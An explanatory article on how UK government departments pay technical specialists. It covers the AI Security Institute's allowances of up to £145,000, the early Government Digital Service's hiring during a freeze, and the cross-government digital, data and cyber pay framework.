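# Pay flexibilities at the UK AI Security Institute and in British government technical hiring

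## How civil servants are paid, and where AI specialists do not fit

Pay flexibilities let British government departments pay some staff more than ordinary salary scales allow. Departments use them mostly for skills that private employers also want, such as software engineering, data science and cyber security. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, pays technical staff up to about £145,000 a year by adding a large allowance to an ordinary civil service salary.

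### Grades and pay ranges

The civil service pays people by grade. A grade is a rank attached to a post, based mainly on how much responsibility the post carries. From lowest to highest, the usual grades are administrative assistant, administrative officer, executive officer, higher executive officer, senior executive officer, Grade 7 and Grade 6. (The lower number is the more senior grade.) These are called delegated grades because each department has delegated authority to set their pay.

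The Senior Civil Service (SCS) is above Grade 6 and has one set of pay ranges for all of government. Deputy directors are in pay band 1, directors in band 2 and directors general in band 3. The permanent secretaries who head departments have separate pay arrangements.

The table gives the SCS pay ranges from April 2026, taken from the government's *Practitioner Guidance on the 2026-27 Senior Civil Service Pay Framework*. The first row is an example from the delegated grades, the post of *Head of Finance and Business Services AISI*, which AISI advertised in summer 2026. The advert does not give a grade, but the salary and the post's position just below a deputy director suggest Grade 6.

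| Level | Typical post | Minimum | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delegated, probably Grade 6 | Head of finance at AISI | £69,675 | £82,860 |
| SCS band 1 | Deputy director | £86,000 | £117,800 |
| SCS band 2 | Director | £105,000 | £162,500 |
| SCS band 3 | Director general | £135,000 | £208,100 |

AISI's £145,000 ceiling for technical staff falls in the upper half of band 2. The ordinary scales pay for responsibility rather than scarce skills, so a researcher on them would have to become a director to earn that much. Directors normally run a sizeable part of a department, whereas good machine learning researchers often manage nobody. Some are also very young, such as the head of the AISI team that attacks models' safeguards, who was 25 in May 2026.

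### Who sets what

Central government sets a yearly limit, called the pay remit, on how much each department can increase its pay costs for the delegated grades. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Service Pay Remit Guidance 2026 to 2027* (2026) sets the limit at 3.5 per cent for 2026-27. It applies to the total pay bill for these grades rather than to each person, so a department can give some groups larger rises than others. Exceeding the limit requires Treasury approval, normally from the Chief Secretary to the Treasury, the minister in charge of public spending.

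New allowances and increases to existing ones generally count towards the 3.5 per cent, while employer pension and National Insurance contributions do not. A department with a pay bill of £100 million has £3.5 million to distribute, so a hundred new specialist allowances of £35,000 would leave nothing for anyone else's pay rise. Allowances under the cross-government digital pay framework, a scheme for people with assessed digital and cyber skills, are exempt from the calculation, but most others are not.

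Ministers set pay for the senior civil service (SCS) after the Senior Salaries Review Body, an independent panel, recommends an annual award. The Cabinet Office then issues detailed rules to departments. In 2026 the government accepted the panel's advice in part. Every senior civil servant was due a 2.5 per cent rise, each band's minimum went up by £5,000, and a further 1 per cent of the SCS pay bill went to a new scheme of performance-based progression. The Treasury has a separate control on very high salaries, which has applied to pay above £174,000 since June 2025.

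No single body can decide to pay AI researchers more. A department knows which people it is failing to hire, but the Cabinet Office and the Treasury control exceptions to the pay rules, and both have to consider every other department that would want the same exception.

### Base pay, allowances and pensions

Base pay is the salary. Official documents also call it consolidated pay, meaning that a rise becomes part of the starting point for next year's rise. A non-consolidated payment, such as a bonus, does not change the salary. An allowance is a regular sum on top of base pay, usually attached to a particular role, skill or working pattern. A department can in principle withdraw it when the reason for it no longer applies.

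Pensionable pay is pay that counts towards the employee's pension. It is worth more in the civil service than in most private firms because civil servants have a defined benefit pension, which promises an income based on their pay and length of service, however investments perform. For the finance post in the table, the AI Security Institute quoted an employer contribution of 28.97 per cent, or £20,184 a year on the starting salary of £69,675.

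If a department raises someone's base pay by £10,000, it also pays a further £2,897 in employer pension contributions. A non-pensionable allowance of £10,000 brings no such contributions, so it costs the department less and is worth less to the employee than the same amount of base pay. Comparisons between civil service and private salaries therefore understate the public offer if they leave out the pension, and overstate it if they treat a non-pensionable allowance as salary.

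The SCS already has a narrow allowance for critical specialists, the Pivotal Role Allowance. It is removable and non-pensionable, and a person who changes roles loses it. Under the *Practitioner Guidance*, a department must show that the recipient is at real risk of leaving, for example because another employer is headhunting them. It must pay in instalments tied to milestones, and total payments across the organisation should not exceed 0.5 per cent of its SCS pay bill, though individual payments are not capped. Departments should not use the allowance to attract new staff, and nobody below the SCS can have it, which rules out most of the people a new AI laboratory needs to hire.

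### Why pay moves slowly within a grade

The ranges in the table look fairly wide, but people mostly don't work their way up them. New entrants to the AISI finance post, for instance, "are expected to join on the minimum of the pay band", so the £82,860 maximum is a poor guide to what an outside candidate will earn.

Staying longer in a job also does little to raise pay. Some departments still have old schemes in which staff move up a pay step each year, but the cost of those steps counts towards the pay remit. The Cabinet Office and the Treasury will not consider a request for extra money that involves automatic progression for time served. For 2026-27 they have also ruled out requests for new capability-based or performance-based pay schemes, although departments can still apply to join the digital pay framework.

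That leaves the annual award. Someone who started the finance job at £69,675 and received a full 3.5 per cent every year would take about five years to reach today's maximum, and by then the maximum would very likely have risen too.

Senior civil servants now have slightly better prospects. From April 2026, a deputy director in the lower three-quarters of the pay range gets a permanent rise of £1,000 for an "Achieving" rating, £2,000 for "High Performing" and £3,000 for "Exceeding", with smaller sums for those higher up. This is added after the other parts of the award, so a high-performing deputy director on the old minimum of £81,000 would first go up to the new minimum of £86,000, then to £88,150 with the 2.5 per cent rise, and finally to £90,150. Still, leaving annual awards aside, a deputy director who started at £86,000 and received the top rating every year would need about eight years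 of these payments to reach £109,850, three-quarters of the way up the range. The government reviews the scheme each year and has told departments not to assume it will continue.

That leaves promotion as the main way to a substantially higher salary. Under the *Practitioner Guidance*, a newly promoted senior civil servant normally gets a rise of no more than 10 per cent or the minimum of the new band. A move to another post at the same level brings no rise. These rules are tolerable for a career administrator, who can expect promotion every few years and builds up a pension in the meantime. They suit an AI researcher badly, because someone who may intend to stay for only two or three years gains little from later promotions and a pension, and can move to a company that pays the full market rate from the first day.

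### The AI Security Institute

AISI began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, a small government team set up under the then Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak. "Frontier" refers to the most capable AI models of the day. Sunak told The New York Times that the idea came from a meeting in Downing Street that year with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026). The team became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its staff test leading models before and after release to see whether they could help someone carry out cyberattacks or make chemical or biological weapons, whether their safeguards can be bypassed, and whether they show signs that they might escape human control. In April 2026, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to Anthropic's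 Mythos model for safety testing. AISI also does its own research and funds outside researchers.

In late 2026 the AI Security Institute gave its budget as £66 million a year and its technical staff as more than a hundred. The government has since promised an additional £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which reported the plan just before the October 2026 Budget. Paying a hundred people £145,000 each would cost £14.5 million before pensions and National Insurance, less than a quarter of the annual budget. AISI therefore needs permission to pay researchers well more than it needs money. It also has few legal powers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) established it as "not a regulator", with no responsibility for decisions about releasing a model and with companies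 sharing information voluntarily. Because it cannot compel anyone, the institute depends heavily on having staff whom the companies take seriously.

Staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) are legally civil servants, though people often suppose that it stands outside the civil service. Its own publicity encourages this belief, with managers describing it as designed "like a startup in the government". AISI calls itself a directorate, or division, of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It is not an arm's-length body, which a department funds and oversees but does not run from day to day. The finance post came with the Civil Service pension, the Civil Service Code and the Civil Service Commission's recruitment rules. Every central pay rule applies to AISI unless somebody with the authority to waive it does so. Being a separate legal entity would not automatically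 exempt AISI, since the Cabinet Office applies the pay remit to many arm's-length bodies too.

In July 2026, after Andy Burnham became Prime Minister, the government decided to abolish DSIT and divide its work among other departments. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee examined the decision in September. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) states that AISI "will move to the Cabinet Office". The move looks well under way, since the Cabinet Office announced the appointment of AISI's new vice-chair in September (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026), though AISI's website still placed it within DSIT in November. (The same reorganisation created a new "AI Taskforce" to run AI strategy, which is separate from the 2023 taskforce.) The legal position on pay stays the same, because the Cabinet Office, like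 DSIT, is a government department staffed by civil servants. In practice, however, AISI will belong to the department that writes the pay rules from which it needs exceptions.

How large those exceptions would need to be depends on what AI companies pay. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that many AISI staff gave up "multimillion-dollar pay packages" at AI companies for jobs that, below the senior leadership, pay at most £145,000, or about $195,000. A multimillion-dollar package is worth at least $2 million, roughly ten times that maximum. This may exaggerate the yearly difference, because much of the pay at such companies comes as shares that employees receive over several years. Spread over four years, $2 million comes to $500,000 a year, still more than two and a half times AISI's maximum. At the same exchange rate, a director general at the top of band 3 earns about $280,000.

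## An earlier attempt: the Government Digital Service from 2011

The British government had tried to bring technologists into Whitehall, its central departments, before it created AISI. In 2011 the Cabinet Office set up the Government Digital Service (GDS), a central team that built websites and online services and vetted departments' technology spending. GDS competed with private companies for staff, but it had to hire during a recruitment freeze and advertised for developers on an ordinary civil service grade.

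### A review and a minister

GDS began with a review of Directgov, which was then the main government website. Francis Maude, Minister for the Cabinet Office in the new coalition government, asked Martha Lane Fox, an internet entrepreneur and the UK Digital Champion, to carry it out. Her letter to Maude, *Directgov 2010 and beyond* (2010), called for "revolution not evolution" and recommended a single website for all government services and a single Cabinet Office team under a chief executive for digital. Much of her case was financial. According to the Cabinet Office's *Digital by default proposed for government services*, her report estimated that moving 30 per cent of public contacts online could save more than £1.3 billion a year, and that moving half could save £2.2 billion.

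In November 2010, Francis Maude said he was minded to accept the proposals in full and had already asked officials to recruit an executive director (Maude, *Francis Maude's reply to Martha Lane Fox's letter*, 2010). The post went to Mike Bracken, who had run digital development at the Guardian. He started on 5 July 2011 and reported to the government's Chief Operating Officer (Government Digital Service, *Mike Bracken appointed as HMG Executive Director for Digital*, 2011).

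Chris Chant, the civil servant first in charge, told Tom Loosemore, who had helped Lane Fox with the review, to "Get the people you need", according to the Government Digital Service's *A GDS Story 2010*. Four people started work in January 2011 and eleven more joined from February. In May they published a prototype of what became GOV.UK, which had taken 12 weeks and £261,000, according to the Government Digital Service's *A GDS Story 2011*. Most of the existing staff in Directgov and the other teams that GDS absorbed had to reapply for jobs that summer.

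### Hiring during a freeze

The coalition had frozen outside recruitment of permanent civil servants as part of its spending cuts. The Department for International Development's *Recruitment exceptions to December 2012* gives the general rule. Frontline posts, "business critical" posts and the graduate Fast Stream were exempt, but a department had to approve each use of the exemption. Departments were also not supposed to get round the freeze by hiring agency staff or interims (temporary workers, often senior, who are not on the payroll). Maude told Parliament in December 2014, in an answer republished by Parallel Parliament (2014), that every contractor, consultant and interim in the Cabinet Office had required central approval since the 2010 election.

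GDS could therefore hire during the freeze if its own department, the Cabinet Office, gave permission. In the last quarter of 2014, the Cabinet Office approved the recruitment of 76 people across the department, at a cost of £2 million (Cabinet Office, 2015). Twenty were at Grade 6 or 7 and one was in the Senior Civil Service. The stated reasons included "specialist skills not available in the Civil Service" and a commitment to apprentices and graduate interns.

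The Cabinet Office had made some appointments without open competition. In March 2011 the Labour MP Tom Watson (2011), in *Government rides roughshod over civil service rulebook*, accused the department of making 30 appointments, including its head of digital communications, through an exception meant to help unemployed people. Watson was an opposition politician making a partisan case, and appointments by exception can be lawful, but the episode shows how quickly a fast appointment can become a political complaint. Rules on temporary posts were loosening, however. The Civil Service Commission's *Annual Report, 2012-13* mentions new guidance on hiring people on fixed terms to fill immediate skills gaps.

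GDS began its own recruitment campaign in October 2011. In *The second lever* (Government Digital Service, 2011), Bracken asked for developers, product managers, interaction designers, web operations engineers, technology architects and specialists in digital engagement. Several of these jobs barely existed in government. Bracken defended hiring during cuts by pointing to the cost of telephone calls. He wrote that the public had made at least 693 million calls to government services in 2009-10, at over £6 each, and that more than 150 million of these were "self-reported as avoidable". On those figures, the avoidable calls cost over £900 million.

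The pay on offer was unremarkable. In early 2012 GDS was recruiting developers to the Cabinet Office's Band A, which covered Grades 6 and 7. One reader of GDS's *A simple guide to applying for a job at the GDS* (2012) quoted the advert as offering a "total package" of up to £73,000. Etienne Pollard, a GDS deputy director, explained in the comments that this included the employer's pension contribution, which another reader called "very naughty". Employer contributions at that level were just over a fifth of salary, so the maximum salary was probably about £60,000, or roughly £90,000 in 2026 prices.

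The application process also put developers off. Candidates had to fill in a long form with evidence of each "competency", the civil service term for general abilities such as leadership and teamwork, and recruiters could not see a CV. After complaints, GDS cut the application to a CV and a written statement within three weeks, as its *Trying out a new application process for developers at GDS* (2012) explained.

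That removed the form but kept the competencies. Almost two years later, the Government Digital Service's *Applying for a job at GDS* (2013) still warned that an application lacking evidence for even one competency could not go to interview. A web operations engineer had to show they could coach colleagues as well as manage Linux servers, although coaching a netball team would count as evidence. Another post with the same title, *Applying for a job at GDS* (2015), finally announced that GDS no longer asked every candidate for a statement covering all the competencies.

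### Finding leaders for other departments

GDS also helped other departments hire. After years of outsourcing, many had nobody who could write a job description for a product manager or judge the applicants. A new Recruitment Hub offered them template job descriptions and advice on salaries, and its staff would sift and interview candidates for senior posts, according to GDS's *Talent scouting* (2013).

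The hub approached people directly and used specialist recruitment agencies, both common in business but unusual in government. The Government Digital Service's *100 technical hires* (2014) reported that by August 2014 the hub had placed more than 100 people in a year. They included a chief digital officer from Vodafone for the Department for Work and Pensions and a chief technology officer from Electrolux for the Ministry of Justice. GDS credited its success largely to candidates' "latent desire to do something for public good" and the example of teams already doing the work.

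*Hire the head and the body will follow* (Government Digital Service, 2015) lists over 120 senior appointments, 90 senior interims and 172 service managers (the people who run a particular public service) whom GDS had helped to hire or train by July 2015. More than two in five of the senior people were temporary. When a reader of *Recruiting digital and technology specialists* (Government Digital Service, 2014) objected that contractors "have no loyalty", GDS replied that it would always have a mix of permanent and interim staff, since interims were useful for urgent or short-term needs.

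### Growth, and who filled the posts

In 2011 Puffbox, a blog about government websites, quoted plans for GDS to have a headcount of "up to 200". GDS passed that within two years. The figures below come from *Digital transformation in government* (2017) by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament. Staff numbers are full-time equivalents and include interim staff.

| Year | Budget | Staff | Share who were interims |
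| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2011-12 | £19.8m | 173 | about 20% |
| 2012-13 | £36.9m | 228 | about 20% |
| 2013-14 | £61.4m | 345 | about 20% |
| 2014-15 | £90.8m | 493 | about 20% |
| 2015-16 | £96.2m | 653 | up to 41% (January to March 2016) |

The 20 per cent figure is GDS's own estimate. GDS held no data on its interims before 2015-16, even though each of them was supposed to have central approval.

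If a fifth of GDS's 493 staff in 2014-15 were interims, it had about 395 permanent staff. If 41 per cent of its 653 staff were interims a year later, it had about 385, so practically all of that year's growth came from temporary staff. In November 2015 the government awarded GDS £455 million over four years, and the money arrived faster than GDS could recruit civil servants. GDS still relied on temporary workers in 2016-17 because the civil service was short of the skills it needed, according to Civil Service World's *Shortage of civil service skills forces GDS to 'rely heavily' on temporary staff*. By November 2018 it had only 45 interims alongside 751 employees, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Government Digital Service* (2018).

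### What GDS achieved

GDS's clearest success is GOV.UK, which opened in October 2012. By December 2014 every department had moved its website there. The National Audit Office (NAO) also credited GDS with changing the approach to technology across government. Departments took up agile development, building services in short stages and testing each stage with users. In the NAO's 2015 survey, three-quarters of respondents agreed that the new digital leaders were breaking down barriers between IT and the rest of their organisations. This is the best available evidence that hiring senior outsiders helped, though it measures opinion.

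The savings are harder to judge. GDS reported that its controls on technology spending had saved £1.3 billion in the five years to April 2016. (Lane Fox's report gave a similar figure, but that was a forecast of yearly savings from moving services online, so it does not confirm GDS's claim.) Government internal auditors gave only "moderate assurance" for the 2015-16 claims, because they were based on projections in business cases. In 2013 the National Audit Office had judged that 41 per cent of savings from the controls were likely to last. If the same share of the £1.3 billion lasted, it would come to about £530 million, still well above GDS's combined budgets of £305 million for the period.

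By that calculation GDS paid for itself, but mainly by reducing what other departments spent. These savings support employing people who can tell when a supplier's quote is too high and giving them the power to refuse it. They are much weaker evidence about the services GDS helped to build.

In 2012 GDS and the departments chose 25 busy public services, called exemplars, to redesign from end to end. The results were mixed. By March 2015, 15 were live and five more were open to the public in trial form. GDS later compared ten years of expected benefits with development costs for the 22 exemplars that had data, and the benefits exceeded the costs in only 12. In nearly two-thirds of the exemplars, better web pages had not led departments to reconfigure the old systems behind them or make them more efficient. The new technologists could change what the public saw fairly quickly, but they had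 much less effect on departments' internal systems, which other people ran.

### Conflict with departments and the departures of 2015

GDS's power over spending made it enemies. In Global Government Forum's interview *Mike Bracken, former head of the Government Digital Service (GDS)*, Bracken said the first two years had required "remedial and instant intervention" because government technology was in a terrible state. He thought this period had unfairly affected how people saw the rest, and that much of the work had been collaborative from the start. But the National Audit Office found that GDS and its partners had conflicting objectives for a new system for paying farm subsidies, and many of the departments it interviewed had similar complaints about other exemplars.

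A small central team can override large departments only while a minister backs it. Maude had secured both the spending controls and the political backing, and he left the Cabinet Office after the May 2015 general election. Bracken left that September for the Co-operative Group. *Government Digital Service* (Foster, 2015) lists others who had left or were leaving: Bracken's deputy Tom Loosemore, the directors of strategy and design, the head of user research and the head of the transformation programme. The technology news site Computing reported that Bracken then hired four former GDS colleagues at the Co-op.

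Turnover at GDS was unremarkable, but the people leaving were the ones who had founded the organisation, which an average over several hundred staff does not show. Six permanent staff had resigned since May, about 2 per cent of the workforce. Turnover in the year to September was 19 per cent, even counting fixed-term appointments and secondments that had ended, compared with 30 per cent in the Cabinet Office as a whole. Labour's Chi Onwurah called the departures a "haemorrhaging" of digital talent, while the cabinet secretary, Jeremy Heywood, said GDS had lost "two or three other people" besides Bracken and had recruited good replacements.

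GDS kept its funding after Maude left, receiving a £455 million settlement two months after Bracken's departure. But it probably lost the ability to insist that departments do what it wanted. It had wanted them to use Verify, its system for checking people's identity online, but had to soften that demand, and by 2017 nine of the 12 services on Verify also let users log in another way. Its leadership was also unsettled. Bracken's successor lasted ten months, and the next head, Kevin Cunnington, had changed much of the top team by March 2017, according to Computer Weekly's *GDS changes start from the top* (2017). *Dynamic capabilities in the public sector*, a working paper that draws on interviews with current and former staff, gives a less political explanation, that GDS undermined itself by successfully spreading its skills and methods to the departments.

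### The present GDS, and what AISI did differently

Today's GDS is a larger body with the same name. After the 2024 election the government moved GDS and other central digital teams into DSIT. The department's permanent secretary told MPs that staff had already transferred for all practical purposes (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2024). *GDS seeks two leaders to 'pilot and scale AI projects'* (Trendall, 2025) reports that by May 2025 the enlarged GDS was advertising for deputy directors at up to £117,800. GDS also pays allowances to specialists in lower grades, under the digital pay framework that followed the period described here. In August 2026 its advert for a *Senior Service Designer* (Government Digital Service, 2026) offered a base salary of £56,850 and an allowance that could bring the total to £70,950.

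AISI copied much from the GDS of 2011. It had a senior political sponsor in its founder, Rishi Sunak, presented itself as a start-up inside government, brought in leaders from outside, and hired technical staff on fixed terms. Sunak left Downing Street in July 2024, but two later prime ministers have kept the institute going. AISI has less power than GDS had, because it can test companies' models only if they agree, whereas GDS could hold up a department's project until it met the required standards.

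The largest change is in pay. The early GDS relied on public spirit to attract people to jobs at ordinary civil service grades, and used interims when it could not recruit enough civil servants. In March 2017, the National Audit Office described government's digital specialists as still "seeking flexibility on pay". AISI has a written scale of allowances for its technical jobs, so candidates can see the higher figure before they apply. After adjusting for inflation, AISI's £145,000 maximum is about 60 per cent more than a GDS developer could have earned in 2012.

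## Paying for assessed skills: the digital pay framework

When departments pay technologists more, they usually do so through the cross-government digital pay framework. Base pay still depends on grade, but the framework adds an allowance based on the job and how well the person does it, so two software developers at the same grade can earn different amounts. GDS had no such framework when it was recruiting developers in 2012.

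### From six roles to a cross-government scheme

Departments first had to agree on what the jobs were. In May 2016 the government asked a central team for the Digital, Data and Technology profession (DDaT, a label many documents still use) to work with them on this. A 2017 government statement, republished as WiredGov's *In tech and talented?*, describes early results, including a common list of roles and a set of career paths. The team had also been dealing with pay disparities and with departments competing for the same people. A common list helps with both, because two departments can only compare what they pay a "developer" if they mean the same job by it.

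By January 2019 the profession had a business case for specialist pay, summarised in an annex to the UK government's *Government Evidence to the Senior Salaries Review Body* (2019). The general rules were fairly open at that time. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Service pay remit guidance 2020/21* (2020) let any department ask to reward staff for becoming more capable in their jobs, provided the department could assess capability properly and was not reintroducing pay rises for time served.

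The framework began at about the same time. According to Civil Service World, it originally covered six roles: service designer, software developer, infrastructure engineer, technical architect, security architect and data scientist. Only people at senior executive officer grade or above could receive an allowance, which was at most about £10,000 a year. In its 2022-23 accounts, the Ministry of Justice credited the framework with helping to raise the total pay of its technology staff by £22 million in a year, though some of that may reflect a larger workforce.

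In April 2024 the government was revaluing the allowances to keep up with the market. In a written answer to Parliament, *Electronic Government* (2024), Alex Burghart, then a Cabinet Office minister, declined to publish the framework because of "market sensitivities", so outsiders can't see exactly what changed. According to the Government Digital Service, an updated version was approved in March 2025 for use by all departments. The Home Office now pays allowances of up to £18,721, which suggests the revaluation was generous, unless the earlier £10,000 maximum was only a rough figure.

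The framework was extended to cyber staff gradually. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Service Pay Remit Guidance 2025 to 2026* (2025) mentioned them in a heading, but the rules underneath covered only digital and data roles. The 2026-27 guidance renames the scheme the Government Digital, Data and Cyber Pay Framework and includes roles from the government's cyber profession. These roles were included before the cyber capability framework, which would define their skills and levels, had been published. In July 2026 Emran Mian (2026), the permanent secretary of DSIT, told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that a public trial version was still to come.

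### From job description to allowance

A department first looks in the Government Digital and Data Capability Framework for a role that matches the post. This public catalogue of digital jobs lists the skills for each role and the level required in each, from awareness to expert. Government Digital and Data's *Research your new role* explains that departments use the catalogue to write job descriptions and to carry out the yearly assessments that allowances depend on. In principle, a post that matches no eligible role brings no allowance, even if the skill is scarce.

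The Home Office publishes the procedure and rates for its two allowances in some detail, and each job advert states which one applies, if any (Home Office's *Digital Capability Allowance*). The Pay Framework Allowance appears to be the department's version of the cross-government scheme, while the Recruitment and Retention Allowance is the department's own scheme, with separate rates. For both, the Home Office assesses people against six skills chosen for the job.

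The Home Office's *Pay Framework Allowance (PFA)* sets out the steps for the first of these. A candidate who does well at interview receives a provisional offer and has to accept it before the skills assessment begins. The candidate then has ten working days to complete an online form, rating their own ability in the six skills and giving evidence for each. The Home Office has another ten working days to decide the proficiency level, which determines the allowance. Security checks go on at the same time, so the assessment need not delay the start date. But the candidate has to accept the offer before knowing the salary, which for a Grade 7 post outside London could be anywhere from £62,732 to £80,400.

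The table shows the Home Office's 2026-27 rates outside London for new entrants, who start on the minimum base salary.

| Grade | Minimum base salary | Largest allowance | Maximum total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Senior executive officer | £49,850 | £7,550 | £57,400 |
| Grade 7 | £62,732 | £17,668 | £80,400 |
| Grade 6 | £76,879 | £18,721 | £95,600 |

The limit applies to total pay, and the Home Office gives the same limit for every location. The base salary for a Grade 7 recruit is £4,000 higher in London, which apparently limits the allowance there to £13,668.

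The Home Office doesn't publish the value of each proficiency level under this allowance, but it does for the other one, in the Home Office's *What is the Recruitment Retention Allowance (RRA)?*. That scheme has four levels:

- Baseline: fully competent in the role.
- Practitioner: consistently well above the normal standard.
- Expert: a leader in the profession who also coaches others.
- Guru: an "influential thought-leader" with a reputation across the wider industry.

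Candidates learn from the job advert whether the interview panel will assess them or they will fill in an online form after a provisional offer. Either way, a Head of Role, who oversees that type of job, confirms the level. The amounts below are for a Grade 7 data specialist, and the totals assume a new recruit outside London.

| Level | Allowance | Total pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | £0 | £62,732 |
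| Practitioner | £4,261 | £66,993 |
| Expert | £7,102 | £69,834 |
| Guru | £9,950 | £72,682 |

Being fully competent therefore earns nothing extra. Other departments have been more generous at the lower end. *Civil Service salary and package explanation*, a post by a former civil service hiring manager, describes a department with five levels, from "Developing" to "Accomplished", where even someone who had barely passed the interview got some allowance. Its example is an advert for an engineer in London with a base salary of £54,700 and a maximum of £80,000, so the allowance could be as much as £25,300.

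After the first year the department reviews the allowance annually. Someone who has improved can move up a level without changing jobs, which the ordinary pay system rarely allows. Whether this pays better than promotion depends on the scheme. A Grade 7 "guru" in data earns £72,682, but anyone promoted to Grade 6 earns at least £76,879 without an allowance. Under the Pay Framework Allowance, the best-paid Grade 7 recruit gets £80,400, which is £3,521 more than the Grade 6 minimum. But the allowance is not pensionable, so once employer pension contributions of 28.97 per cent are included, the new Grade 6 is about £600 better off. The framework therefore greatly narrows the pay gap between specialists and managers, but promotion still generally pays more.

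### How a department joins

Under the Cabinet Office's 2026-27 pay remit guidance, a department that wants to use the framework must write a business case and agree it with the reward team in GDS. The Government Chief People Officer, who leads human resources for the civil service, can then approve the case in place of the Chief Secretary, as long as the roles match the agreed profiles.

Departments usually have to fund the allowances from savings on contingent labour, by hiring fewer contractors and paying their own specialists more. The Cabinet Office may also accept a case with clear evidence that the allowances will avoid future costs. Either way, the allowances are exempt from the pay remit.

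This exemption matters because the official pay bill leaves out contractors, consultants and agency staff. Suppose a department with a pay bill of £100 million gives a hundred Grade 7 technologists the largest Home Office allowance, at a cost of almost £1.8 million a year. If the department saves £3 million on contractors as a result, it is better off, but the saving does not appear in the pay bill. Without the exemption, the allowances would use up half of the £3.5 million available for everybody's pay rises.

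The funding rule suits departments that already spend a lot on contractors. A department that has left its technical posts empty has no such spending to cut, so it would have to argue that it is avoiding future costs, which is harder to prove.

The government has refused to consider any other capability-based pay scheme since at least 2025-26, while it works on a wider pay strategy. A department that wants to pay its vets or engineers by assessed skill, as it could have proposed in 2020, now has to wait. It can still ask for higher pay to solve a particular recruitment problem, but that is a separate type of case, which officials consider only by exception.

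### Slow take-up

Thirty-five organisations had adopted the framework by April 2024. Two years later the number was 36, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), which summarises a letter Mian sent to the Public Accounts Committee on 11 May. The updated framework was approved for all departments between the two counts, but this seems to have brought in hardly any new organisations.

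Existing members may have extended the scheme to more staff in the meantime, which a count of organisations would not show, and some of the 36 may use it for only a few roles. When the Government Digital Service (GDS) advertised for a pay and reward lead, the job included persuading departments to "adopt, or expand their use of" the framework, Civil Service World reported. In 2025 GDS was recruiting another manager for the same work. It gave the team's priority as a unified system of roles, assessments and pay across government, which was still an aim about five years after the framework began.

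The government has tied the framework to a target of making digital, data and cyber specialists 10 per cent of the civil service by 2030, up from about 5 per cent in 2026. Computer Weekly reported that the government's 2023 estimate was 4.5 per cent, half of what it needed. The share rose by about half a percentage point in those three years and has to rise by another five points in the next four. GDS put the digital community at more than 30,000 people in 2025, so doubling it would take roughly 30,000 more if the civil service stays the same size. The main apprenticeship scheme, TechTrack, is due to supply 2,000 of them.

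In his May letter, Mian wrote that GDS sets standards and runs central programmes but "does not directly control departmental hiring decisions, workforce mix, or pay implementation". Departments control these, within central limits on headcount, pay and spending. He warned that a department with the money and a clear need for permanent digital staff might still be unable to recruit them, and might keep using contingent labour.

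This admission is awkward because the framework depends on departments replacing contractors with employees. Since only employees count towards headcount, a department under pressure to cut staff numbers can have good reason to keep a contractor even when an employee would be cheaper. Mian's estimate that the framework could save £105.5 million a year assumes that departments make the switch. He suggested that the Treasury and the Cabinet Office might need to exempt some trainee programmes from headcount limits and, if necessary, strengthen the requirements on departments.

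In his July letter, Mian added that reforms to the pay framework, intended to make pay for specialist digital and AI roles more competitive, were due by the fourth quarter of 2026-27. The government would track adoption of the framework alongside recruitment, retention and the use of contractors. Mian also conceded that "we do not have clear AI demand forecasts", so the government was redesigning pay for AI specialists without knowing how many it needed. GDS's digital workforce strategy, previously planned for June, would now come out by the third quarter.

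### Departments still compete with each other

The 2017 statement listed competition between departments among the problems to solve. In 2023 the National Audit Office still found recruitment "fragmented across government", according to Civil Service World's *Civil service’s digital skills gap is ‘getting worse’ and threatening reforms*. Under the 2026-27 pay guidance, departments should consider how their awards could reduce "the internal market for skills", meaning civil servants moving between departments for better pay.

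The framework should help, because it gives departments the same roles and a common set of rates. But each department still has its own base salaries, decides whether to join, and can run its own scheme alongside the framework, so extra pay can still differ between departments at the same grade. In one set of adverts from Government Digital & Data, all for senior executive officers, the Cabinet Office offered a software developer up to £4,537 on top of salary. FCDO Services, which provides technology and logistics for the Foreign Office, advertised for a lead security architect and mentioned only a location allowance of £1,750, although security architect was one of the framework's six original roles.

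Pay also differs within a single department. At the Home Office, a Grade 7 on the Pay Framework Allowance can earn £7,718 more than a Grade 7 data specialist on the top rate of the other scheme. The scarcity of some skills may justify the gap, but an employee's easiest way to a higher allowance may be to move to a post covered by the other scheme. The second scheme also covers higher executive officers, one grade below the starting point of the original framework.

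Keeping the central rates secret probably doesn't help much, because departments' pay teams can see them and job adverts show the maximum. The secrecy mainly affects candidates, who can't tell what their skills would be worth elsewhere in government, and outsiders who want to judge whether the rates are sensible.

### The burden of assessment, and allowances that can shrink

Every allowance needs evidence against six skills and a specialist to check it, and must be reviewed each year. The hiring manager describes scoring interview answers with "a huge pile of spreadsheet mapping". The people best able to judge the evidence are the senior technologists that departments are short of. Some of this work is unavoidable if pay is to depend on skill, because without it the allowance would soon become a routine supplement for anyone with the right job title.

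Self-assessment partly rewards people who are good at writing about their work, which was one of the complaints about GDS's old application forms. The present system is better because the evidence concerns technical skills and most of the writing comes after the interview, when only successful candidates have to do it.

The allowance is also insecure. Home Office staff on the Pay Framework Allowance have no contractual right to it. They lose it if they move to a post that does not qualify, and the department can reduce or withdraw it at any time. For a Grade 7 on the maximum, that puts 22 per cent of pay at risk. Staff on the Recruitment and Retention Allowance normally get three months' notice of a cut.

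Allowance rates seem to change over time. In August 2024 the Home Office (2024) advertised a Grade 6 architecture post with an allowance of £5,500 to £13,700. Its current range for architecture at that grade is £5,100 to £12,000. The older figures match today's rates for delivery and IT operations, so the department may have moved the job to a different category instead of cutting the rate. The minimum base salary for Grade 6 has risen by more than £7,000 since then, so a new architect is better off overall.

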